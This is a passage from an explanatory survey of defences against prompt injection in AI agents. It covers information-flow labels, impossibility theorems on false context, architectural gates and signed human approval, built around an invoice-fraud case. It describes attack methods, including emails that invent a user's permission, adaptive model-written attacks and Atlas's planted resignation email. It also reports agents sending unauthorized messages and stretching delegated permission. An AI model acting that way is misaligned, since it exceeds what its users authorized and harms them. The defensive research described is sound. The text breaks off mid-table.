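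Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent, unlike an ordinary one, can't add a step when a result shows that one is needed, unless its planning model had already provided for that situation. In some tasks, a child agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the parent's program continued with the wrong data. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

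### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is more flexible than fixing the whole plan in advance. Software labels every piece of data by its source or secrecy and restricts what the agent may do after it reads data with a certain label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built this way at Microsoft.

An integrity label marks data as trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When a model or tool combines several pieces of data, the software computes the label of the result with a join, written ⊔:

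$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}, \qquad \{A, B, C\} \sqcup \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}$$

Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is labeled untrusted, and text that draws on two documents is labeled as readable only by people who may read both. The agent may make a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make the call and the values in it are both trusted. It may send data only to recipients whom the data's label permits.

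Applying these rules directly would paralyse an agent. A language model mixes everything in its context, so software has to label the model's output with the join of all the labels in that context. Once Dana's assistant had read one invoice, all its later decisions would be untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label a model's context as an open problem. *APPA* (2026) notes that some systems track only the inputs that seem to have influenced an output. The guarantee fails if such a system misses an input that did influence the output.

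When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES keeps it out of the planning model's context by storing it in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the variable's contents, but FIDES treats its context as untrusted from then on. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES calls the planning model again after each step, so the plan can change as the task proceeds.

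Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. FIDES fetches the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model summarize them into a second variable, and sends that variable to the colleague. The user's request alone determines that a message is sent and who receives it, but the emails still influence what the message says. Costa and colleagues point out that one of the emails could instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary. It could also ask for a false one. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

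The same choice arises in case B. If the policy requires every value in a payment to be trusted, FIDES blocks the false account number. It also blocks the amount on every genuine invoice, because the amount comes from an outsider too.

#### One bit of untrusted data

Many tasks need only a small piece of information from untrusted text. For example, an agent deciding whether to create a calendar entry needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no and record in the label that the answer carries a single bit. A policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit.

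However, even a one-bit answer can convey a false claim. If the program uses the quarantined model to check whether the finance director has approved the 30,000-euro payment, the model may return "yes" because the supplier's email contains that claim. Limiting the answer's length does not prevent this.

The guarantee for secrets has a similar gap. FIDES prevents an agent from copying confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but an observer can still draw conclusions from the tools the agent calls. If an agent emails a lawyer only when a contract contains a certain clause, anyone who learns of the email learns something about the contract. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, a stronger property that rules out such leaks, but judged it too restrictive in practice. Garby, Gordon and Sands object in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that an attacker can make such leaks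 efficient.

#### What FIDES stopped and what it could not do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against a basic agent without policies, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded with policies, by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES. The researchers inspected such cases for all their agents and excluded those where the policy had blocked the action, where the policy allowed the action, or where the attack changed a text without changing the agent's actions. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an agent could have passed on a falsified text without breaking it. The researchers also say their test policies didn't check tool arguments, so the result isn't evidence that FIDES stops a false account number.

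The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right actions depend on data that the agent has to read first.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Actions depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
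| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Some of the losses reflect GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model wouldn't prevent other failures, because the policy is designed to stop the agent from acting on instructions in a file from an outsider. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read such a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Once the agent has read the file, its context is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment.

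### Planning around the policy

FIDES doesn't give its planning model the policy, so the model can break it unnecessarily, for example by opening a variable whose contents the task doesn't require. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model the labels and the rules for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it plans to make next. The enforcement software stays the same, so a poor plan can waste time but can't get around the policy.

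Studies usually measure the drawbacks of these defences by comparing a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that may do anything. The researchers also object to this comparison, arguing that in practice companies don't let unprotected agents take consequential actions without asking someone. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help, while FIDES completed 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals over the whole benchmark, about half of FIDES's 36.8, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

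For attacks, this comparison is fair to the defences. But human approval is also meant to catch the model's own mistakes, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a data-flow policy doesn't catch those. The figures are also based on the assumption that the person approves every harmless action and stops every harmful one.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA prevented all of these attacks, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with every model. However, the tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and it could do either without reading what strangers had written on the page.

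Other tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list in an email. No planning model can write the program in advance, because the email determines the actions. If PRUDENTIA opens the email, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions separately. It can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which means explicitly deciding to treat it as trusted. The user then makes one decision instead of ten, and the agent carries out the list on its own, including any item that an attacker has added and the user has missed.

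## The argument that no fixed policy can stop every misdirection

The defences in the last two sections all refuse some things that users want, such as a first payment to a new supplier. Better engineering can reduce these losses, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack that relies on a false context without also blocking some legitimate actions. A policy here is any rule for deciding whether an agent acts, based on what the agent can observe. A policy of never acting would stop every misdirection, but only by blocking every legitimate action.

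### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. If the claim is false, the email can misdirect the agent without containing a hidden instruction. A defence that ignores everything in the email will ignore the false claim, but it will also ignore a genuine approval.

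Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe what makes such an action right or wrong using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. For example, a diagnosis may pass from a patient to a doctor but should not reach the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which the researchers extend from disclosures to actions in general. The last column applies them to Dana's payment.

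| Parameter | Question about the action | In case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request or information? | The supplier or a fraudster |
| Receiver | Who receives the result? | The holder of the new account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | Dana's company and the supplier |
| Information type | What is the action? | A payment of 4,800 euros |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority does it happen? | Dana's request to pay approved suppliers |

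An attacker can supply a false value for one of these parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An invented approval falsifies the transmission principle, and the altered invoice in case B falsifies the sender. An agent that gets all five right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can influence that judgement with invented reasons. For example, an email might say that an important client has been waiting for days and may leave, in which case a quick reply would serve the user if the claim were true.

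### Theorem A.1

The formal argument has three premises. Some action is appropriate in one state of the world and inappropriate in another. An attacker can bring about the second state while the agent observes exactly what it would in the first. The agent's decision depends only on what it observes.

Let *V* stand for the checks available to the agent, including the time and money it can spend on them. In a state *w*, after making these checks, the agent observes

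$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))$$

where *z_V* is the verified evidence and *u_V* is everything else, such as unverified claims in an email. The observation includes the agent's memory and the whole history of the task. A policy π_V gives the probability that the agent takes action *a* after a given observation. The function ok(*w*, *a*) equals 1 if the action is appropriate in state *w* and 0 if it is not.

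Two states *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ form an indistinguishable pair if

$$\mathrm{ok}(w^+, a) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{ok}(w^-, a) = 0, \qquad O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-)$$

and an attacker can produce the unverified part of *w*⁻ by changing only inputs under the attacker's control, without contradicting the verified evidence. Theorem A.1 states that for every such pair and every policy,

$$\pi_V(O_V(w^-), a) + \big(1 - \pi_V(O_V(w^+), a)\big) = 1$$

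The first term is the chance that the agent acts under attack, and the second is the chance that it blocks the action when the action is proper.

Both states produce the same observation, so the policy assigns the action the same probability *p* in both. The two error probabilities are therefore *p* and 1 − *p*, which add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Under a deterministic policy, such as a fixed rule in a reference monitor, one of the errors has probability 1.

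This argument uses the same kind of reasoning as Proposition 1 on DelegateGuard, where the monitor could not distinguish two messages. The mathematics is simple, and the argument's force depends on whether indistinguishable pairs exist in practice.

### The theorem applied to the changed account

In case B, let *a* be the payment of 4,800 euros to the new account. The states *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are two possible explanations of the same invoice, with the same account number. In *w*⁺ the account belongs to the supplier, who has changed banks and sent the invoice. In *w*⁻ it belongs to a fraudster, who has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sent the invoice from there. The software has verified that the supplier is approved, that the email came from the supplier's mail system and that the account differs from the one on record, all of which are true in both states.

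If the assistant trusts the invoice, *p* is 1 and the fraud always succeeds. If it pays only accounts on record, *p* is 0 and the fraud always fails, but the supplier's real change of account is always blocked too. An assistant that pays 30% of the time pays the fraudster with probability 0.3 and blocks the real change with probability 0.7. Random decisions also help attackers who keep trying. At that rate, if the decisions are independent, a fraudster who sends five such invoices has an 83% chance of being paid at least once.

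The theorem therefore allows a policy to close case B, but only by refusing the honest payment.

#### How a verifier removes the pair

Suppose the company phones the supplier at a number it already has. An honest supplier confirms the new account in *w*⁺ and denies it in *w*⁻. The verified evidence now differs between the two states, so Theorem A.1 no longer applies to this pair, and the assistant can pay in *w*⁺ and refuse in *w*⁻. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted verifier removes the ambiguity if it correctly reports whether an action is appropriate.

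The theorem also covers only one action at a time. Paying is right in *w*⁺ and wrong in *w*⁻, but holding the payment and phoning the supplier may be right in both. Delaying a payment does some harm, but much less than permanently refusing it.

A new check can leave other indistinguishable pairs in place. A fraudster might take over the supplier's phone number, or deceive the employee who answers. In a corollary, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian assume that every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair for some action. It follows that no policy escapes the trade-off, whichever set is used. They do not prove the assumption, but they expect such pairs because attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts and each check covers only some of them.

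In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that an adversary can "always" construct a context in which a blocked flow of information looks legitimate. The theorem does not establish that, as they acknowledge in the appendix. Whether a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. A company whose agent only pays suppliers could list the facts that matter and find a reliable source for each. This would be much harder for an assistant that answers all of Dana's email.

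### When to act, refuse or check

The theorem gives the two errors equal weight, but they rarely cost the same. Suppose, purely for illustration, that paying a fraudster costs Dana's company the full 4,800 euros, that blocking a genuine invoice costs 60 euros in late fees and staff time, and that a phone call costs 10 euros and always gives the right answer. Let *q* be the share of attacks among invoices that look like this one. The expected costs are

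$$\text{pay: } 4800\,q \qquad \text{refuse: } 60\,(1-q) \qquad \text{check: } 10$$

| Share of attacks | Pay | Refuse | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | **€4.80** | €59.94 | €10.00 |
| 1 in 100 | €48.00 | €59.40 | **€10.00** |
| 1 in 2 | €2,400.00 | €30.00 | **€10.00** |
| 9 in 10 | €4,320.00 | €6.00 | **€10.00** (refusing costs less) |

Paying without a check is cheapest if fewer than 1 in 480 such invoices are fraudulent, and refusing is cheapest if more than 5 in 6 are. Between those rates, the phone call is cheapest. If no check is possible, paying is cheaper when fewer than about 1 in 81 are fraudulent, and refusing is cheaper otherwise. Larger payments justify checks at lower rates of fraud. For an invoice of 48,000 euros, the first threshold falls to 1 in 4,800.

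The check does not have to be perfect. If it missed 1 in 10 attacks and 1 in 100 invoices were fraudulent, the missed attacks would add 4.80 euros to the expected cost. That would bring the total to 14.80 euros, still well below the cost of always paying or always refusing.

The relevant rate, *q*, is the fraudulent share of invoices that report a changed account, not of all invoices. If, in every 10,000 invoices, 1 reports a fraudulent change of account and 49 report a genuine one, *q* is 1 in 50. The policy can also change this rate, since a company that pays changed accounts without checking is an attractive target. A threshold based on last year's fraud may therefore be too lenient.

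### What the experiments measured

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how current systems handle false contexts. The theorem does not depend on these results, and most of the tests measure poor judgement when the agent had enough information to refuse.

#### Detectors that see only the email

The researchers used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the assistant already has authority to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, the clause is neutral and may say that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the commands typical of earlier prompt injections.

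Two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, achieved AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the claim than to one without it, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

Detectors of this type therefore offer little protection against false claims of authority. But the detectors received only the email and not the user's request, so they had no information about what the user had authorized. A detector with access to the request and the company's records would have more information, but the researchers did not test one.

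#### A safety-trained model that sends more

In the next test, two assistants with a tool for sending email received the same emails. One used Llama 3.3 70B and the other used SecAlign 70B, a version of that model trained to resist prompt injection. The user either asked only for a task such as a summary, or also authorized a reply. The table shows how often each assistant sent an email, in percent.

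| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claim of authority | Reply authorized, neutral email | Reply authorized, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

SecAlign, the safety-trained assistant, was much more likely than Llama to send an email without permission. The false claim contributed little, raising the rate by only 4.2 points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both assistants mostly failed to detect that the user hadn't asked for a reply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught SecAlign to react only to familiar attack patterns, or may have been based on a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action. They compared only one safety-trained model with its baseline, so the result does not show that safety training generally has this effect.

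Neither assistant sent an email in response to any of 4,300 attacks that people had written for a public competition. The user had also asked for a warning about suspicious content, and Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks while SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

A read-only grant would have prevented all the unauthorized emails in this test, because a summary doesn't require the sending tool.

#### Attacks that adapt to the agent

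Fixed test emails can make an agent look safer than it is. For 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorized sending an email, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant that ran on the same model. Each scenario allowed three separate series of up to 15 attempts, and a third model judged each attempt and gave feedback. The assistant sent an unauthorized email in 145 scenarios (96.7%), compared with one (0.67%) for the original fixed emails.

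The first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so persistence explains only part of the increase. The attacking model also had better guidance than an ordinary test set offers, including advice on which kinds of false claim to prefer. The most common successful strategy was to make it look as if the user had given permission. The best emails, unchanged, also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

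The set-up favored the attacker. The attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt, which an outsider might not be able to do. The prompt also instructed the assistant to send without asking the user first when it considered sending appropriate.

The invented permission arrived in an email rather than through the channel the user used to give instructions, so software that tracks where data comes from could have distinguished it from a real instruction, even though the model did not. The software could also check whether the user had given such permission in an earlier email by searching the user's sent messages. For many of these attacks, then, some check would distinguish the attack from the legitimate request it resembles.

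In a variant, the attacking model was supposed to use only arguments, such as the harm a delay might cause, without inventing any permission. It rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but had a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2. Some of its successful emails broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat the result as qualitative.

#### Permission that spreads to another request

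Two further experiments had no attacker, so they measured overstepping. In the first, a user let an assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that scope. With no earlier exchanges to learn from, three models carried out that request in 29.9% to 36.2% of 300 scenarios. After several requests within the scope, the rate was 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who can shape those early exchanges could exploit this kind of learning.

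In the second experiment, a colleague's message asked for both an internal task that the user had authorized, such as creating a ticket, and a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and Sonnet 4.6 in 6. The user had not explicitly ruled out such messages. When the user added that external communication required their approval, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 sent none, and GPT-5.2 sent them in 12% of scenarios. A gateway that refused unapproved messages to external addresses would apply the same limit without relying on the model.

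### The Defense Trilemma

A different impossibility result concerns software that rewrites prompts before a model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call this software a wrapper. They represent all possible prompts as a space *X* and give each prompt *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper is a function *D* that turns each prompt into another one. They prove that it cannot have all three of these properties:

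- It is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, which means that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, which means that every rewritten prompt is safe.

The proof assumes that *f* is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space is connected (all in one piece) and Hausdorff, a mild condition under which any two distinct points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it also leaves unchanged any point that safe prompts approach. Since the space is connected, they approach at least one point *z* outside the safe region, with a score of exactly τ. The wrapper leaves *z* unchanged, so it isn't complete.

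Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold τ is 0.5. A wrapper could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and turn each larger number *x* into 1 − *x*. This wrapper is continuous and makes every prompt above the threshold safe. It fails only at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this failure has no practical importance if the response at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

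If the score also rises faster near *z* than the wrapper can lower it, they derive the stronger result that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe after rewriting. The example above does not meet this condition.

#### Continuity and real text

Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, with nothing between one string and the next. Bhatt and colleagues respond that a continuous function can be fitted through any finite set of scores. Their theorem holds for each such function, but the failure it guarantees may occur at a point that corresponds to no actual text.

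The paper also proves a version for finite sets of prompts, which does not assume continuity. It shows that a complete wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. If the wrapper replaces an attack with a safe prompt and leaves that safe prompt unchanged, both end up the same. Filters are supposed to work this way, so the finite version permits a complete defence, though one that discards the difference between the attack and its replacement.

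In the experiments, the researchers scored a grid of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and applied various wrappers. Their theorem predicted that three cells of the grid would stay unsafe under one smooth wrapper, and all three did, along with 65 others. But the researchers had designed that wrapper to move prompts almost sideways instead of towards safety. Wrappers that could jump far enough across the grid left no unsafe cells, but the theorem did not apply to them because they weren't continuous.

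Bhatt and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out filters that block a prompt outright, checks on a model's output, human review, changes to the model, and systems with several components. A reference monitor that refuses a payment is also outside the theorem.

In the trilemma, danger is also a property of the prompt alone, because *f* depends only on *x*. But in case B, the same invoice is harmless if the supplier sent it and harmful if a fraudster did. Any score based only on the text would be the same for both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is more relevant to misdirection because it covers this situation and doesn't assume continuity.

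### The case that architecture is necessary

Impossibility results about models can also support architectural defences. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will separate commands from data. Because instructions and retrieved documents reach the model in one stream of tokens, an attacker can imitate any sign of a genuine command that the model learns to rely on, such as a label or a formal tone. Training can make attacks less frequent, but a guarantee needs a record of each text's origin that an attacker cannot forge by changing the text, and software outside the model to enforce the separation.

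This argument has been stated as a theorem that an attacker has a probability above zero of fooling any learned classifier that separates commands from data by content alone. The proof is a sketch, and the theorem as stated has a trivial exception, since a classifier that treats everything as data never accepts a false command, though it also ignores the user. The proof must also assume that the classifier accepts some genuine commands and that an attacker can write text the classifier cannot distinguish from them. With these assumptions, the argument becomes another case of an indistinguishable pair.

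Architecture is also necessary only when a company needs a guarantee. A company that can tolerate occasional failures might accept a well-trained model. Bhattarai and Vu reject this for high-stakes work, because even a 5% attack success rate is too high when a single attack can expose a password.

Their own design combines a gate for actions, labels that control the flow of information, and a separation between the component that reads untrusted material and the one that acts. The gate is a reference monitor in which a function σ allows or denies each action the model picks from a finite list. If σ is deterministic and correctly built, contains no language model, and checks every action, no model output can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies.

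Bhattarai and Vu report no tests of the design. Their proposed targets include no prohibited tool calls, wrongful blocks in fewer than 5% of cases, and a loss of less than 10% in task success. The losses measured for multi-CaMeL suggest the task-success target will be hard to meet.

#### Whether necessary means sufficient

An architectural boundary can be necessary without being sufficient, and Bhattarai and Vu claim only that theirs is sufficient for authorization. Their gate stops actions that the policy forbids, but it doesn't stop harm through actions that the policy allows, such as a harmful email from someone with permission to send email.

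This guarantee does not rule out the fraud in Case B. If the gate cannot distinguish a genuine change of account from a fraudulent one, then by Theorem A.1 it will either allow payment to the fraudster or block payment to the supplier. If the fraudster is paid, the guarantee still holds because σ allowed the payment. The separation of commands from data also holds, because Dana ordered the payment and the account number was used only as data.

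Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that nobody can design a gate that recognizes every unsafe action. They agree, but reply that the gate only has to enforce the policies that people specify. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to choose between the two errors in case B.

A narrower guarantee can avoid the question of what is appropriate. For agents that plan before they act, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a machine-checked criterion under which an injection must not make the agent reveal any secret it wouldn't otherwise reveal.

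### Official views on whether the problem is solvable

Bhattarai and Vu cite the fix for SQL injection as a precedent for an architectural solution. In this older attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and a badly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed values to the database separately.

In December 2025, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Prompt injection therefore "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and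 advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The two sources disagree less than it seems, because David C also recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, as Bhattarai and Vu do. David C's warning is about the model itself, while Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee is about the actions that a gate permits. The comparison with SQL also has a limit that neither source discusses. Parameterised queries completely fix SQL injection by preventing a typed value from running as a command, but they don't check whether the value is correct, so they will still store a fraudster's account number in place of a supplier's.

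David C likes the simplicity of one safeguard, which reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The Record, a news site, notes that the person who proposed it acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Like the rule that treats the writer of an instruction as the requester, this safeguard would stop Dana's assistant from paying any invoice.

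Later official advice also assumes that some attacks will succeed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners recommend that organisations introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to start small and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

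OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) takes a similar view of the company's own products. It describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people, and says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI had trained a model to attack Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one attack the model found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and expects that continuing to find attacks and train against them will keep reducing the risk.

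These statements are expert judgements, not proofs, and they concern prompt injection in general. Atlas can visit any website and do much of what its user can do in a browser, so its makers cannot list in advance every fact it may need to verify. The statements are weaker evidence about an agent with one narrow task.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) comes closer to the argument from context. It compares detecting an advanced attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. Such a model might avoid most of the errors in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, where the user's request already gave a reason to refuse, but in case B it would still have to ask the supplier.

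## Approval by a person

A phone call to the supplier would settle case B, and Dana can make one even if her assistant cannot. Many agent programs pause before a consequential action and ask a person to approve or refuse it. The person may know, or be able to find out, a fact that the agent cannot verify. Approval avoids the trade-off in Theorem A.1 only when the person learns something that distinguishes the legitimate action from the attack.

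For that to happen, the person has to see what the action will do, know the fact that makes it right or wrong, and pay attention. Suppose Dana's phone shows a request to pay 4,800 euros to a supplier she has approved. If the request leaves out the account number, she cannot see what the fraudster changed. If it includes the number, she can see where the money will go, but she doesn't remember the supplier's old account, so she can't tell that it has changed. A note that the company has never paid this account would give her a reason to phone the supplier. She would still need to call, because an honest supplier that had changed banks would trigger the same note. She will call only if she reads the note, which she may not do after approving forty ordinary payments that day.

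### Binding the approval to the call

Software can ensure that the action Dana approves is the one that takes place. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gateway for this purpose, which builds on Kodathala's earlier work on aiAuthZ. They take their model from a European rule for remote payments. Under that rule, the code that authorizes a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The gateway extends this to every argument of a tool call. Dana's payment would go through these steps:

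1. The assistant sends the proposed payment to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, Δ, and stores it. Δ includes the tool, every argument and the user in whose name the assistant is acting.
3. A policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway draws an approval card from Δ for Dana to open on her phone.
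4. If Dana approves, her phone signs a value computed from the stored call.
5. The gateway checks the signature and executes the stored call once. If the assistant submits different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

The signed value is

$$c = H(\mathit{label}, h, \mathit{id}, n, g), \qquad h = H(\Delta)$$

where *H* is a collision-resistant hash, *h* is the digest of the call, *id* identifies this approval and *n* is a nonce. If Dana also ticks "allow similar", *g* is the digest of the limits on that standing permission. Changing a single digit of the account number changes *h*, so the signature no longer fits.

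The source of the card's text matters as much as the signature. If the assistant wrote the text, Dana could be approving a false description. The gateway therefore builds the card from Δ, lists every recipient and account in the title, and marks new recipients. The assistant's explanation appears only in a collapsed box labeled as untrusted.

### A confirmation the agent cannot produce

An approval adds no protection if a compromised agent can give it. When the agent asks for approval in a chat and waits for "yes", anyone who can write in that chat can answer, which may include the agent. A one-time code is harder to guess, but it doesn't specify an action, so an agent that receives the code can use it to approve a different call.

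Kodathala and colleagues use a passkey, a private key that stays on the user's device and signs only after the user unlocks it. The agent never holds the key, so it cannot compute the signature. The signature can also prove to an outside arbitrator that Dana's phone signed this exact payment, which the shared-secret tags in aiAuthZ cannot do.

The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols against an attacker who here controls the agent and everything it can reach. Their proofs rest on three assumptions about the approval step:

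- Only the holder of the device can register the user's first passkey.
- The page that displays the card is honest, because a passkey does not display what it signs.
- The user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.

When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The guarantee that the gateway executes only what Dana's phone signed depends only on the assumption about registration. Concluding that she also saw that call requires assuming an honest page. An engineer can check both assumptions, but no inspection of the system can confirm the assumption about how Dana decides.

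An attacker therefore cannot have a person approve one call and then get a different one executed, provided that every consequential action passes through the gateway, the gateway and the phone are sound, the page displays the call accurately and registration is protected. A person can still approve a harmful call that the card shows correctly. In case B, the card would show the fraudster's account number accurately, and Dana's signature would be valid.

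Engineers can close part of this gap by binding each approval to the call the person approved, but common agent software often doesn't do this. The researchers measured binding in eight approval mechanisms from widely used agent frameworks and protocols. Three bound the approval to the call, one did so partially, and four still allowed the call to change after approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and a Microsoft design already had sound binding.

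### Tests with simulated approvers

In the gateway's tests, the approvers were either language models or simple programs with assumed error rates, and no people took part. The results therefore show what the design makes possible, but not how often Dana would notice a fraud.

In 27,108 scripted trials, the researchers compared the full design with weaker ones. Four of the attacks changed, repeated or extended an action after approval. With a moderately attentive approver, these attacks always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session, and never succeeded against the full design. For changed and repeated actions, the full design's result follows from binding the approval to the exact call, much as DelegateGuard's perfect score followed from its rules. The attack that extended an approved action to a new recipient still succeeded in 20% of trials against the other designs with binding,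 because the approver sometimes missed the new recipient.

The card's effect depends more on the approver. In 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the agent described the action the user expected while requesting a different one. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Card with agent's explanation | Card alone |
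|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the task | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54 | 54 | 5 |

The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without a person's approval. Until the researchers removed the agent's explanation, the card was useless to an approver who believed the agent.

They also had 15 current language models judge 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. In one example, an email included a recipient the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which omitted that recipient, and refused it when they read the card, which listed the recipient. The card also led them to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had put placeholder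 text where a real message would be. Excluding the refusals caused by placeholder text, the figure would be about 2%.

Showing the card on a phone instead of the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. But the researchers never tampered with the computer's display, so they did not test the main advantage of a separate device.

### What people approve

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can recognize the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier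 step.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
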